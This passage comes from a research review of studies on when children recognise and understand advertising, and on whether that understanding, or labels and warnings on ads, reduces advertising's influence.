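| Bijmolt and colleagues, 1998 | Ages 5 to 8 | Either of two correct pictures out of three | 69% | 67% | 7% |
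| Owen and colleagues, 2007 | Age 7 | About two of four pictures | 60% | 50% | 20% |

Corrected for guessing, the seven-year-olds' picture score drops to 20 percent, almost exactly the share who explained persuasion in words, which leaves little evidence of implicit understanding beyond what the interview found. This result depends on Ali's estimate of how many pictures the children chose. If they chose only one and a half on average, guessing would account for 37.5 percent and the corrected score would be 36 percent, so the interview would have missed some of what they knew.

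The correction is also rough because children who don't know the answer rarely choose at random. They pick the brightest picture, or the one with the cereal in it. Macklin's 12 percent suggests that something in the other pictures attracted the children. The proper remedy is a control group that chooses among the same pictures without having seen a commercial, but Ali found that none of the earlier researchers had included one.

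In Ali's own experiments, children aged four to nine in Britain and Indonesia watched either a commercial or part of a programme, then pointed to one of five doll's house models (a shop, a kitchen, a dining room, a living room or a garden) to show where the clip was meant to send a doll. The task showed no early understanding of what commercials are for. Ali concluded that the interview studies had been about right, and that children gain this understanding at seven or eight.

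An unpublished thesis by Ballard-Campbell (1983) had already suggested this. He put the advertised toy in all three of his photographs so that children couldn't choose correctly just by matching the product. Four-fifths of the eight-year-olds chose the photograph of the shop, and three-quarters could explain the purpose of the commercial in words. Only a third of the six-year-olds chose the shop, as expected from guessing, but a fifth of them could explain the purpose, so the interview revealed understanding in those children that the picture test missed.

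Open-ended questions miss some of what children know, as Bijmolt's results with five-year-olds show. But the picture studies offer little reason to believe that three- or four-year-olds understand what a commercial is for. The picture studies that controlled better for guessing and matching got results closer to those of the interviews.

### Knowing that an advertisement is there to persuade

Children come to understand persuasive intent late, whichever method is used to test them. Oates, Blades and Gunter (2001) showed children aged six, eight and ten a cartoon with unfamiliar commercials for sweets, bubble gum and a fruit drink, and asked them the next day what the commercials were for. According to the Advertising Association's *Children and commercial communications* (2011), a review commissioned by the British advertising industry's think-tank, none of the six-year-olds, a quarter of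 the eight-year-olds and a third of the ten-year-olds talked about persuasion. Carter and colleagues' figure of 40 percent for 11- and 12-year-olds fits this gradual increase, although they used a different commercial in another country.

More structured questions change children's scores but don't change the age pattern much. Chan and McNeal (2006) gave a multiple-choice questionnaire to 1,800 Chinese children aged 7 to 12. Guessing would have been right 20 to 40 percent of the time, depending on the question, yet only children over eight scored above 50 percent on every question.

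To measure understanding of persuasion, the Dutch survey asked children whether each of three commercials wanted them to like the product. They said yes an average of 1.88 times out of three, or 63 percent of the time. "Yes" was always correct, so a child who guessed would average 1.5. Rozendaal and colleagues combined the three answers to reduce the effect of chance. This makes each child's score steadier, since a guesser has only a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right, but it doesn't lower the average score from guessing. If every child who didn't know the answer guessed, about 25 percent knew it. The same calculation for selling intent gives about 65 percent.

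Both corrected figures may be too low, because they adjust for guessing and some children who answered "no" may not have been guessing. A child who believes that commercials are only meant to get people to buy things might answer "no" with confidence. The figures could also be too high if children said "yes" to please the researcher. Their recognition scores are evidence against this, because getting 5.50 out of 6 meant saying "no" to most of the programme fragments. The true share of these children, who were ten years old on average, who understood persuasive intent is probably between 25 and 63 percent.

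According to the same survey, understanding of persuasive intent rises noticeably at about ten, but 12-year-olds still fall short of adults. Such a comparison uses adults' own answers as the standard, so it can't show how well the adults understood. Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg (2011), in *Children's understanding of advertisers' persuasive tactics*, used a more independent standard. They asked 34 advertisers of children's products what effects they intended to achieve with six tactics, including humour, repetition and celebrity endorsement, then tested how well 209 children and 96 adults understood those intentions. Children's understanding again rose markedly around ten, but the age at which they caught up with adults differed from tactic to tactic. Giving a single age for "understanding persuasion" is therefore misleading, since the same child may understand one tactic but not another.

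### The link with theory of mind

Age itself does not explain how well children understand advertising. If Moses and Baldwin are right that children need theory of mind to grasp an advertiser's intent, then children who understand other minds better should also understand advertising better than others of the same age.

Lapierre (2015), in *Development and Persuasion Understanding*, found that primary school children who did better on theory-of-mind tasks understood selling intent better, even after he accounted for their age and language ability. The work grew out of his dissertation, *Development and Persuasion Processing* (2013), for which he recruited 79 children aged six to nine and their parents.

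Lapierre's control for language ability is also relevant to the dispute about interviews. If interviews measured only how well children talk, theory of mind should have predicted little after that control. Lapierre's result suggests that interviews also measure differences in how children think about other people's aims.

The evidence is still thin. The sample was small, and a correlation at one point in time can't show that theory of mind produces an understanding of advertising. Parents who often discuss other people's motives with their children might improve both. Lapierre reports a link with understanding selling intent, but Moses and Baldwin's account gives more reason to expect one with understanding persuasive intent, because persuasion is about changing minds. As in the Australian and Dutch studies, the children in Lapierre's study knew less about persuasive intent than about selling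 intent.

### When the advertisement is part of something else

Nearly all these ages come from studies of television commercials. Owen, Lewis and colleagues (2013), in *Is children's understanding of non-traditional advertising comparable...*, report interviews with 134 British children aged six to seven and nine to ten about television commercials and other kinds of advertising, including programme sponsorship, licensed products, brands placed in films and video games, and advergames, which are games built around a brand. The interviewers used both open questions and prompts. The children understood television commercials much better than the other kinds, and had the most difficulty with brands placed in films and games.

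Kunkel's cereal experiment had suggested why. When a can of drink sits on a table in a film scene, nothing marks where the advertising starts or ends, and nobody recommends the drink. To recognize the can as advertising, a child has to realize that a company may have paid to put it there, which requires knowing how films make money.

Children also struggle to recognize advertisements on web pages, even though each one occupies its own area of the screen. Ali showed British and Indonesian children invented pages and asked them to point to any advertisements. Fewer than a third of the six-year-olds could identify them. Levin's five-year-olds scored 80 percent with television, but the two results aren't directly comparable because a child is much more likely to guess right between yes and no than to hit an advertisement by pointing at random. Corrected for guessing, the television score is about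 60 percent, which is still much higher than the web result. *Children's recognition of advertisements* likewise concludes that young children's recognition on web pages lags far behind their recognition on television.

Children seem to learn to recognize advertisements later still in search results, where an advertisement has the same form as the information around it. Fu (2019), in *Children's ability to identify search engine advertisements in China and the UK*, used 34 invented pages of search results, half with text advertisements and half with picture advertisements. Children could not recognize most of the advertisements until the age of 12. Fu suggests that the embedded format and children's immature cognitive skills both contributed. Pictures didn't make the advertisements easier for the Chinese children to find.

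Children aged 10 to 14 would have had no trouble with the red square and the Bugs Bunny cartoon, but they often miss advertising on social media. *Parents' and children's perception on social media advertising* surveyed children of that age, and one parent or guardian of each, in 501 homes in Santiago, Chile. More than half of the children failed to detect advertising in examples that contained it, and they did worst when it was mixed with entertainment.

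Within each format, older children still recognize advertising better than younger ones. Packer and colleagues describe a South Korean study by An (2019) in which 556 children aged 7 to 11 looked at images from an advergame for a coffee chain. Fourth and fifth graders were more likely than second and third graders to recognize the game as advertising. In a Belgian study by Hudders and Cauberghe (2018), children aged 10 to 12 were better than those aged 7 to 9 at identifying a commercial for a games console inside a film excerpt.

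*Children's Responses to Traditional Versus Hybrid Advertising Formats* (Verhellen, Oates and De Pelsmacker, 2014) compared a television commercial with an advergame among 12- to 14-year-olds. Those who played the game had more difficulty recalling the brand. This may have little to do with understanding, because players have to steer, react and plan, while viewers only watch. Still, the result is consistent with Moses and Baldwin's concern about mental load. Whether children who don't notice the advertising also want the product more is a separate question that requires experiments on the advertising's effects.

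These results suggest that children don't learn to understand advertising once and then apply that understanding everywhere. A ten-year-old who recognizes commercials as well as an adult may still be learning to recognize ads in search results. Adults could also have trouble recognizing ads in a format that is new to them.

### Answering a question and noticing unprompted

In almost every task described here, the researcher lets the child know that there is something to find. The researcher asks whether a clip is a commercial, where the advertisement is on a page, or what it is meant to get the viewer to do. Even the children with the red square, who had to notice the commercial for themselves, had been told to watch for one, which nobody tells them to do at home.

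Wartella and Ettema (1974) came closer to ordinary viewing. They observed the attention of children aged three to eight during a programme with 12 commercials, without asking them questions as they watched. Even the youngest children's attention shifted when a commercial began. But a three-year-old may look up because the music has changed, so a researcher can't tell from attention alone whether the child recognized a commercial. Asking the child may prompt the recognition.

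Recognition scores are therefore best read as upper limits on what children notice unaided. If more than half of the children in Santiago missed advertising when asked about it, more would presumably miss it while scrolling. Similarly, an open-ended question about an ad's intent may undercount what a child knows and still overstate how much of it comes to mind during a cartoon.

The adults in the Dutch survey also answered questions about television commercials that the researchers showed them. Their scores don't measure whether they would notice without prompting that a chatbot was promoting one hotel out of five. Later experiments with chatbots tested this directly.

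## Experiments on whether understanding an advertisement weakens it

Restrictions on food advertising often cover children only up to the age of 12. The usual reasoning is that older children know what advertising is for and can therefore discount and resist it. Interviews and picture tests can show what a 12-year-old knows, but to learn whether that knowledge protects children, researchers have to test whether those who understand a cereal commercial want the cereal less.

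In their 2009 paper on the Dutch survey, Rozendaal and colleagues point out that some researchers had studied how children's understanding of advertising develops and others had studied how advertising affects children, but hardly anyone had combined the two. The few studies that did had conflicting results. Robertson and Rossiter found in 1974 that children who understood advertisers' intent wanted advertised products less, while Ross and colleagues found no such link in 1984.

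Sonia Livingstone and Ellen Helsper compared the two bodies of research in 2006. If understanding protects children, advertising should affect young children most and teenagers least. They did not find this pattern in the research on food advertising, and suggested that advertising persuades people of different ages by different means. For example, a cartoon character might persuade a six-year-old and a good argument might persuade a fifteen-year-old, in which case the teenager's better understanding wouldn't make them harder to persuade.

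Comparing age groups is an indirect test of whether understanding an advertisement weakens it, because fifteen-year-olds and six-year-olds differ in more than their knowledge of advertising. They also differ in how much money they have and how much they care what their friends think.

### How much advertising changes what children like

Packer and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in experiments published since 2010 on people aged 6 to 17. The 38 articles they reviewed report 39 studies, most about food and seven about e-cigarettes. The review covers what young people understood and how they felt about a brand or product, but not what they ate or bought.

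Nine of the studies compared children who saw an advertisement for an unhealthy product with children who saw none, or saw one for something unrelated, in a form that allowed pooling. Because the studies used different rating scales, Packer and colleagues converted each result into a standardized mean difference:

*d* = (average liking with the advertisement − average liking without it) / standard deviation

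The pooled difference was 0.40 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely children's ratings spread around the average. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, the advertisement would raise the average rating by 0.4 points. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen child who saw the advertisement would like the product more than a randomly chosen child who didn't about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if the advertisement had no effect.

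The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 0.64, so the average effect could be slight or fairly large. About 91 percent of the variation in the studies' results reflects real differences between them rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any one advertisement. *Food marketing, eating and health outcomes in children and adults* (2025), a newer review, describes similarly uneven results in 12 randomized trials of television food advertising with children. Five trials found a significant effect on what children preferred, chose or ate, and eight found none on at least one measure.

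The pooled figure shows that advertising can make young people like a product more, but it doesn't measure whether they understand the advertising. When Packer and colleagues split the studies by age, they found this effect both in children up to 12 and in teenagers, which fits Livingstone and Helsper's argument. They lacked the data to establish whether the effect shrinks as children get older.

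### Seven studies of whether understanding helps

Only seven studies in the review tested whether participants who understood more responded less favourably to the product. Five found that they didn't, and two found some sign that they did. Packer and colleagues therefore expect that reducing young people's exposure to advertising will work better than improving their understanding.

The count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Packer and colleagues judged only one of the seven studies to be at low risk of bias, meaning its design was unlikely to have distorted the result. In that study, by van Berlo and colleagues (2020), 98 Dutch teenagers played a pizza-making game with a familiar brand, an unfamiliar brand or no brand. Teenagers who recognized the commercial intent liked the brand as much as those who didn't. But the branded games hadn't increased the teenagers' liking for the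 brands, so there was no effect for understanding to weaken.

Hudders and Cauberghe's study of 180 Belgian children provides little evidence about how understanding an advertisement protects children, because so few of them had that understanding. Only 1 percent of the seven- to nine-year-olds and 12 percent of the older children understood that the commercial inside their film clip was meant to persuade.

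Most of the seven studies were also too small. To show that understanding an advertisement protects children from its influence, researchers must compare its effects on children who understand it and children who don't. Each effect is estimated from only part of the sample, and the uncertainty in both estimates carries over into the comparison. Suppose an advertisement raises liking by 0.4 standard deviations among children who don't understand it and has no effect on those who do, with half the children in each group. A study would need about 780 children to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If understanding only halved the effect, the study would need about 3,100. Most of the seven had fewer than 400.

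Five failures to find protection are therefore about what one might expect even if understanding helped a good deal. They are reason to doubt that understanding advertising keeps a child safe from it, but not to conclude that understanding is useless.

### Studies in which understanding made a difference

Verhellen and colleagues did find a benefit in one condition, in which children watched a film trailer promoting a brand of ice lollies and then played the brand's advergame. In this group, children who didn't know the material was meant to persuade came to like the brand more than those who did. However, the experiment divided 125 children among five conditions, so this comparison splits a group of only about 25.

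A larger experiment suggests that children's understanding of an advertisement and their knowledge of the product together affect how they respond. Tarabashkina, Quester and colleagues (2018), in *When persuasive intent and product’s healthiness make a difference for young consumers*, studied children aged 7 to 13. According to Packer and colleagues, 175 Australian children searched the internet for ten minutes while an advertisement for a cookie popped up three times. Children liked the cookie less if they recognised that the advertisement was meant to influence them and also thought the cookie unhealthy. Those who saw no attempt to influence them and thought the cookie healthy were keener to eat it.

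In Friestad and Wright's terms, persuasion knowledge helped when topic knowledge gave the child a reason to refuse. This makes sense because knowing that a company wants to sell a cookie isn't in itself a reason to dislike the cookie.

The Dutch survey measured children's desire for advertised products more generally. Its 296 children reported how often they watched six programmes surrounded by a lot of advertising, and how often they had wanted each of seven kinds of product when they saw it advertised. Children who saw more advertising wanted the products more often, although exposure explained only 10 percent of the differences in desire. Recognizing advertisements and understanding selling intent didn't change the link between exposure and desire. Understanding persuasive intent weakened that link among children aged ten and over, but strengthened it among younger children. Rozendaal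 and colleagues suggest that younger children who know more about advertising take in a commercial's message more easily but can't yet argue with it.

That explanation is plausible, but the result may be due to chance. Rozendaal and colleagues ran six tests of whether some kind of understanding changed the link, three of them allowing for age, and only one was statistically significant. If understanding made no difference, six independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26). The survey also can't separate cause from effect, because a child who wants a lot of toys may seek out the programmes that advertise them.

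*Advertising Literacy and Executive Function* (2019) avoids relying on children's accounts of themselves by asking the parents of 79 American primary school children how often their children asked them to buy things. Children who understood selling intent asked less often, while understanding persuasive intent made no difference. Among the older Dutch children, only understanding persuasive intent mattered. The studies' outcomes differ, however, since a child can want something without asking for it. Parents who often explain that advertisements are there to sell things may also be the ones who refuse most requests, and their children may have stopped asking.

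Children who understand an advertisement are sometimes more persuaded by it. *Boy's responses to the integration of advertising and entertaining content* (2015) compared catalogues with magazines that featured a brand, and found that boys who were aware of a catalogue's persuasive intent were more persuaded by it. Perhaps these boys knew what a toy catalogue was for and used it as a wish list.

### Disliking advertising

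Scepticism and dislike of advertising have been linked to resistance to it more consistently than factual knowledge has. Vanwesenbeeck, Ponnet and Walrave (2017), in *Young adolescents' advertising literacy and purchase intention in social network games*, showed 780 people aged 10 to 14 a five-minute clip of an online game containing advertising, then gave them a questionnaire. Those who were more critical of the advertising were less inclined to buy the product. Knowing that the advertising aimed to sell and persuade was only partly related to their intention to buy.

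Other studies show a similar split. *Inhibitory control moderates the relation between advertising literacy activation and advertising susceptibility* (Hoek, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2020) summarizes earlier research, most of which linked better activation of factual knowledge to greater susceptibility, though some studies found the opposite or no link. Studies of critical attitudes more consistently found that more critical children were less susceptible.

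These results support the argument for including attitudes in advertising literacy, but the same child answers questions about both the advertisement and the product, often minutes apart. A child who has no interest in the product may find its advertisement annoying for that reason, and a child in a bad mood may give low marks to everything. To show that dislike of advertising protects children, researchers would have to change children's attitudes toward advertising and see whether desire for the product falls.

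### What happens with adults

Most studies of children compare those who already understand what advertising is for with those who don't, and these children may differ in many other ways. Studies of adults can avoid this problem. Nearly all adults know what advertising is for, so researchers can remind a randomly chosen half of a group, for instance with a sponsorship label, and compare them with the other half.

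Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020) pooled results from 61 papers in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*. On average, disclosing that a message was sponsored increased people's persuasion knowledge and resistance, lowered their opinion of the brand, and made the message less credible to them.

This is better evidence that knowledge of persuasion can weaken a message than anything in the research on children. However, a label might lower opinions by spoiling the look of an article or irritating the reader, without prompting any thought about intent. People who think less of a brand may also still buy it. And the experiments test what happens when something brings the knowledge to mind, so they don't show how much it helps adults when nothing does. As Rozendaal and colleagues remark, most adults will admit that advertising can seduce them even when they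 know its purpose, and companies still pay for it.

The research on boys and catalogues contrasts its findings with earlier studies of adults, in which awareness of persuasive intent had reduced persuasion. The difference may come from age, or from how the two groups regard advertising. Adults often see undisclosed sponsorship as an attempt to fool them, whereas nothing is hidden from a boy reading a catalogue.

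### Why knowing may not be enough

Part of the apparent weakness of understanding is a weakness of the questionnaires. In the Dutch survey, the three answers about persuasive intent had a reliability of 0.54 and the questions about desire 0.69, on a scale where 1 means no random error. Random error makes any real link look smaller. A true correlation of −0.30 between two such measures would show up, on average, as

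−0.30 × √(0.54 × 0.69) ≈ −0.18

and a test of whether understanding changes the effect of advertising suffers even more. Asking children about an advertisement's purpose can also change their answers about the product. Some may decide on the spot that they don't want it, because nobody likes to seem easily led, and others may say that they do because they think the researcher expects it. Poor measures can therefore hide protection, but they can also create the appearance of it.

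Better questionnaires wouldn't help if children fail to use what they know. Packer and colleagues describe an Austrian study by Waiguny and colleagues in which children aged seven to ten played a cereal company's game for ten minutes. Children with more persuasion knowledge were generally better at identifying the commercial content, but being absorbed in the game removed this advantage. Children who played the game also preferred the brand more afterwards than those who hadn't.

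Hoek and colleagues tried to measure activation without asking the children about it. They had 48 Dutch children aged 10 to 13 watch commercials in one session and a children's news programme in another, a week apart. After each, the children sorted words as fast as they could. Sorting advertising-related words faster after the commercials counted as evidence that knowledge about advertising had come to mind, and sorting negative words faster counted as evidence of a critical attitude. The children then used a joystick to pull pictures from the commercials towards themselves or push them away. Pulling faster than pushing counted as implicit desire for the products. Another task measured inhibitory control, the part of executive function used to hold back a response.

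Among children with poor inhibitory control, those whose advertising knowledge came to mind more readily were more drawn to the products, but the reverse was true among children with good inhibitory control. Critical attitudes showed the same pattern. Hoek and colleagues conclude that children need to "stop and think" as well as remember what they know.

This would explain why some studies link knowledge to greater desire, among other findings, but the evidence comes from very few children. The commercials also had almost no effect on average. Children rated their desire for the products at 2.32 on a four-point scale after the commercials and 2.29 after the news, and the joystick task showed no overall tendency to move towards the products. The children's stated desire was unrelated to activation or inhibitory control. In the study of the 79 American children, executive function did not affect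 whether understanding reduced their requests, although it was related to how they behaved as consumers.

In 2008, Agnes Nairn and Cordelia Fine offered a more radical explanation based on dual-process theories, which distinguish deliberate reasoning from fast, automatic responses. They argued that advertising can attach good feelings to a brand without the viewer weighing any claim about it. If so, understanding the advertiser's intent may come too late or affect the wrong process, since there is no argument to reject. They concluded that the age at which children understand persuasive intent is the wrong basis for deciding when advertising to them is fair.

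An experiment by Mallinckrodt and Mizerski (2007) fits this account. Harris and colleagues, summarizing it in a later study of advergames, report that seven- and eight-year-olds who had played a game built around the cereal Froot Loops preferred it to other cereals more than children who had played a different game. They were no more likely to say they would ask their parents for it. Mallinckrodt and Mizerski also found no evidence that understanding the game's intent reduced its effect. But a child who understood the intent and simply had fun would produce the same result, so the experiment can't show that the influence bypassed reasoning. The finding about asking parents also suggests that liking formed in this way may not affect what children do.

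That leaves the possibility that children who understand an advertisement see no reason to resist it. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) identifies three motives for resisting: people feel that someone is threatening their freedom, they don't want to change, or they suspect deception. A commercial for a new toy may give a child none of these motives, because the child has no settled view of the toy to defend and may be glad to hear about it.

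Of these explanations, the lack of a reason to resist best explains the contradictory results. It explains why the boys were more persuaded by catalogues they understood, and why understanding made a difference for the Australian children only when they also doubted the cookie. It also fits the finding that critical attitudes predict resistance better than understanding does, if those correlations reflect a real effect. Failure to use knowledge probably matters too, especially in games, but the evidence that bringing knowledge to mind is enough comes mostly from adults, who may be quicker to resent a hidden sponsor. It is harder to judge whether advertisements influence people without any reasoning, because most of these studies measured what people said they liked, not how they came to like it.

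## Experiments on labels and warnings for ordinary advertising

Advertising labels are meant to remind people what advertising is for, because those who know often fail to think of it in time. Guidelines in the United States and Europe call for broadcasters and influencers to use these labels. A label protects people only if they see it, understand it, apply it to the message in front of them and act on it, and experiments on ordinary advertising have found that some people fail at each step.

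### Seeing the notice

Many adults don't look at advertising labels, or don't recognize or remember them. *The Development and Testing of a Child-inspired Advertising Disclosure to Alert Children* (De Jans, Vanwesenbeeck and colleagues, 2018) summarizes several studies. Wojdynski and Evans (2016) studied native advertising, which imitates the articles around it, and found that more than a third of participants did not look at the label. Boerman, Willemsen and van der Aa (2017) found that 56 percent did not recognize the label on sponsored Facebook posts. In two experiments on brands shown within television programmes, 52 percent and 75 percent of viewers could not recall the notice.

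Someone can read a label and forget it within minutes, so the memory figures probably overstate how many people missed it. Eye movements can show that someone looked at a label, but not that they read it.

Children may notice labels even less. De Jans and colleagues asked 24 children aged 8 to 11 to help design a label, and turned their suggestions into six versions. They then placed these on banner advertisements in screenshots of the Nickelodeon website and tracked the eyes of 18 other children. Each child saw 12 labels, and the equipment recorded two looks at a label out of a possible 216. The children looked mostly at the middle of the banners, while the labels were in the top right corner. The researchers moved the labels to the top centre and tested another 24 children, who gave 15 looks to 288 labels. The banners had changed too, so position may not explain all of the improvement.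 The children in this second test still ignored about 95 percent of the labels.

A label gets more attention if it appears before the content. Van Reijmersdal, Rozendaal and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Disclosing Influencer Marketing in Videos*, tracked the eyes of 272 Dutch children aged 10 to 13 as they watched one of two real sponsored videos. One group saw a line explaining that the brand was paying the YouTuber, shown for ten seconds on a black screen before the video. A second group saw the same line for ten seconds over the video's opening, and a third saw no label. Children looked at the early label for 5.3 seconds on average and at the overlapping one for 2.2 seconds. The early label didn't have to compete with the video for attention, an advantage that is hard to reproduce in a chat, where the advertisement may arrive twenty messages in.

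Children may not take in a disclosure even when it appears alone on the screen. In the fish-stick experiment reported in *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children*, 58 children aged 8 to 12 saw white text on a black screen for ten seconds before the video, favourable conditions that labels in ordinary use rarely have. The text stated that the brand was paying the YouTuber to advertise. Afterwards, 79 percent remembered seeing a text, but only 48 percent could report what it was about, although the researchers accepted any answer that mentioned advertising, promotion or the brand.

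### Understanding the wording

Some labels tell many people little even when they see them. Belgian broadcasters mark product placement with the letters "PP". De Jans and colleagues report that when Tessitore and Geuens tested this symbol in 2013, 16 percent of participants recalled it and 21 percent knew what it meant.

In their final experiment, De Jans and colleagues showed children aged 10 and 11 a two-minute excerpt from *The Voice Kids* that featured a brand of chocolate milk. The excerpt carried either the PP symbol or a label developed from the children's designs, with the Dutch for "contains advertising" in yellow on black. Only 2 percent of the children knew what PP meant, while 76 percent understood the new label. On a website with a banner for the same brand, 44 percent understood the existing Belgian label, with the word "Advertisements", and 83 percent understood the new one.

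These figures somewhat overstate how well children understood the new label, because the researchers showed it again when they asked what it meant, so a child could read the answer off it. Across both formats, children who had seen the new label were also more confident that they had seen advertising, scoring 3.72 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.29 for the existing labels. Every child saw some label, so the experiment can't show how much either kind improved on having none.

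Adults also benefit from labels that use words. In *Using Eye Tracking to Understand the Effects of Brand Placement Disclosure Types*, an experiment with 149 participants, Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens found that television viewers recognized product placement best when a sentence accompanied the PP logo. The logo alone was the least effective disclosure.

The largest of these experiments tested the hashtags that influencers commonly use. In 2022, Lin, Chang and colleagues showed 3,149 Taiwanese pupils aged 15 to 18 a social media post about friends sharing alcohol-free Heineken at a birthday party (*Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents’ advertising literacy*, 2026). One group saw the post with no label, and another saw it with hashtags such as "#Ad" at the end. A third group saw a full label, which consisted of an opening sentence naming Heineken as the sponsor,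 a brand tag and the hashtags.

Without a label, 65 percent of the pupils identified the post as an advertisement. Hashtags raised this to 69 percent and the full label to 80 percent. Of every 100 pupils who would otherwise have missed the advertising, hashtags alerted about 13 and the full label about 43. The full label differed from the hashtags in both wording and position, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered more. Even with the full label, which put the sponsor's name at the start of the post, a fifth of the pupils answered that it was not an advertisement.

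### Applying it to the message

A child who reads that a brand paid for a video still has to infer that the video is meant to sell something. In the fish-stick experiment, children who could recall the label agreed much more strongly that the video was meant to sell than children who saw no label (3.92 against 2.66 on a six-point scale). Children who saw the label but couldn't recall it scored 2.94, which was not significantly different from the score of children who saw no label.

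Attentive children are likely both to remember a label and to notice advertising without one, so a comparison based on who remembered the label partly measures attentiveness. A fairer test compares all the children shown the label with all those not shown it. By this measure the label helped, raising the average score for selling intent from 2.66 to about 3.4. But even after ten seconds of text about a paid advertisement, the average child was still unsure whether anyone was trying to sell fish sticks, since 3 on this scale means "No, maybe" and 4 means "Yes, maybe".

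Van Reijmersdal and colleagues likewise found that children paid more attention to an early label but understood little more as a result. They describe a chain in which children who look at the label longer are more likely to recognize it later, those who recognize it better understand that the video is sponsored, and those who understand this are more critical of the sponsorship and like the brand less. Each link was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that early labels work best.

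However, an effect shrinks as it passes through each link, and random assignment determined only which label children saw, if any. The simple correlations are also weak. Having no label correlated at −0.14 with understanding that the video was sponsored, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in understanding. Many children may not have needed the label, since the average score for understanding was already 4.47 out of 6. Their interest in buying, asking for or consuming the product was almost unrelated to which label they saw, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.04.

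### Warning that advertising wants a sale, or that it may be unfair

Advertising labels usually disclose who paid. Rozendaal and colleagues instead had Olec, a spotted monster from a Dutch TV channel, warn children either that commercials are meant to make you like and buy their products or that they are not always fair and are sometimes untrue. The 159 participants, aged 8 to 10, each watched part of a television series on a computer, followed by commercials for a bank, Nutella and a toilet cleaner. They then answered questions about the Nutella commercial.

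The researchers randomly assigned the children to five groups. One saw Olec introduce the break in the usual way, two got the warning about buying, and two got the warning about fairness. For one group in each pair, Olec also appeared in the corner of the screen for three seconds during the commercials, holding a red flag as a reminder. The table gives average answers on four-point scales.

| Warning | Awareness of selling intent | Awareness of persuasive intent | Scepticism | Desire for Nutella |
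|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 2.67 | 2.17 | 3.07 |
| Commercials want you to like and buy | 3.24 | 3.25 | 2.06 | 2.76 |
| The same, with reminder | 3.60 | 2.98 | 2.46 | 2.89 |
| Commercials are not always fair | 3.66 | 3.07 | 2.76 | 2.60 |
| The same, with reminder | 3.10 | 2.69 | 2.85 | 2.68 |

Only scepticism differed significantly between the groups, and only the warning about fairness raised it. The red flag had no significant effect on any measure. The warning about buying did not significantly increase awareness of either selling or persuasive intent. Most children already knew that the commercial was there to sell, so the warning added little on that point.

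Desire for Nutella did not differ significantly in the overall test (p = 0.23). If the warnings had no effect, differences at least this large would arise by chance almost a quarter of the time.

Rozendaal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the fairness warning reduced desire by making children more sceptical. This benefit is an indirect effect, calculated by multiplying two estimates. The warning raised scepticism by 0.91 standard deviations, and each additional standard deviation of scepticism went with 0.26 standard deviations less desire:

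0.91 × (−0.26) ≈ −0.24

The 99 percent confidence interval (−0.53 to −0.05) excludes zero. But random assignment supports only the first of the two estimates. The second is a correlation, and as in the earlier studies of critical attitudes, it may only mean that children who don't like the product are more willing to doubt its commercial. The questions about scepticism also closely resembled the warning. One asked whether the commercial "tells things that are untrue", so some children may have been repeating what Olec had just told them.

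The experiment was also too small to rule out an effect on desire. The analysis excluded 13 children who didn't know the television channel, leaving about 29 in each group. Two groups of that size give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The food and e-cigarette advertisements that Packer and colleagues reviewed raised liking by an average of 0.40 standard deviations. So even if the warning had cancelled the entire effect of a typical advertisement, the experiment probably wouldn't have detected it.

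When Rozendaal and colleagues combined the groups with and without the reminder, children who had heard the fairness warning wanted Nutella 0.46 standard deviations less than unwarned children. The difference is significant at the usual 5 percent level, but not at the stricter 1 percent level that the researchers used for the indirect effects because they were making several comparisons. The warning may well have reduced desire, but stronger evidence would require a larger experiment, preferably one in which children choose real products. This study couldn't offer that choice because the schools had rules against unhealthy food.

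Even if Olec's warning works, it has the drawback that it would cast the same doubt on an honest commercial as on a misleading one. The experiment did not examine whether the Nutella commercial contained anything untrue.

### Wanting the product less

In the fish-stick experiment, too, the claim that a label reduces desire rests on an indirect effect. Asked whether they would like the fish sticks for dinner that day, children gave an average answer of 3.54 on a six-point scale without the label, 3.23 if they had seen it but couldn't recall it, and 3.39 if they could. These differences were not significant. The paper reports that children who recalled the label understood the selling intent better, and that this understanding went with less desire. But that is only one of the paths from the label to desire in the statistical model, and the others partly cancel it:

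| Path from the recalled label to desire | Estimated effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Understanding selling intent | −0.70 |
| Understanding persuasive intent | +0.51 |
| Recognizing advertising | +0.07 |
| Everything else | −0.15 |
| Total | −0.27 |

The total has a standard error of 0.42, so the true total could easily be zero. Children's answers about selling and persuading were probably also correlated, which makes it hard for a model to separate their effects.

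The same experiment tested whether a para-social relationship with the presenter, a one-sided sense of knowing a media personality, weakens the label's effect. The researchers asked, for instance, whether children wanted to be like the YouTuber Enzo Knol and would be sorry if he stopped making videos. Among children with little attachment to him, recalling the label increased their understanding of selling intent, which in turn lowered their opinion of the brand by about one point on the six-point scale. The reduction was 0.63 points with moderate attachment and close to zero with strong attachment. The more attached children apparently understood that the video was selling something but didn't hold that against the brand.

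Attachment did not change how understanding affected desire for the fish sticks, but few of the children were devoted fans, since 60 percent never or almost never watched Knol's videos. However, in an earlier study of a sponsored episode of *The Oprah Winfrey Show*, a disclosure made people less inclined to accept Winfrey's claims about the product only if they did not find her credible.

Lin and colleagues' experiment found no effect, and it was large enough for that to be informative. Intention to buy or try the beer averaged 1.96 on a four-point scale without a label, 2.00 with hashtags and 1.99 with the full label. Given the margin of error, the full label is unlikely to have lowered intention by more than about 0.02 points. Scepticism did not change either, but two of the four questions measuring it asked what pupils thought of posts that hide their sponsorship, and there is no obvious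 reason why a label on this post would change that opinion. The experiment also tested only one post about one drink, which few pupils intended to buy in the first place.

Children sometimes respond to a notice without showing a better understanding of the advertising. *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children* describes two earlier experiments on notices in advergames, including one where the notice interrupted the game. Neither notice improved children's understanding of advertising, but one reduced their preference for the brand and the other reduced their intention to buy the product.

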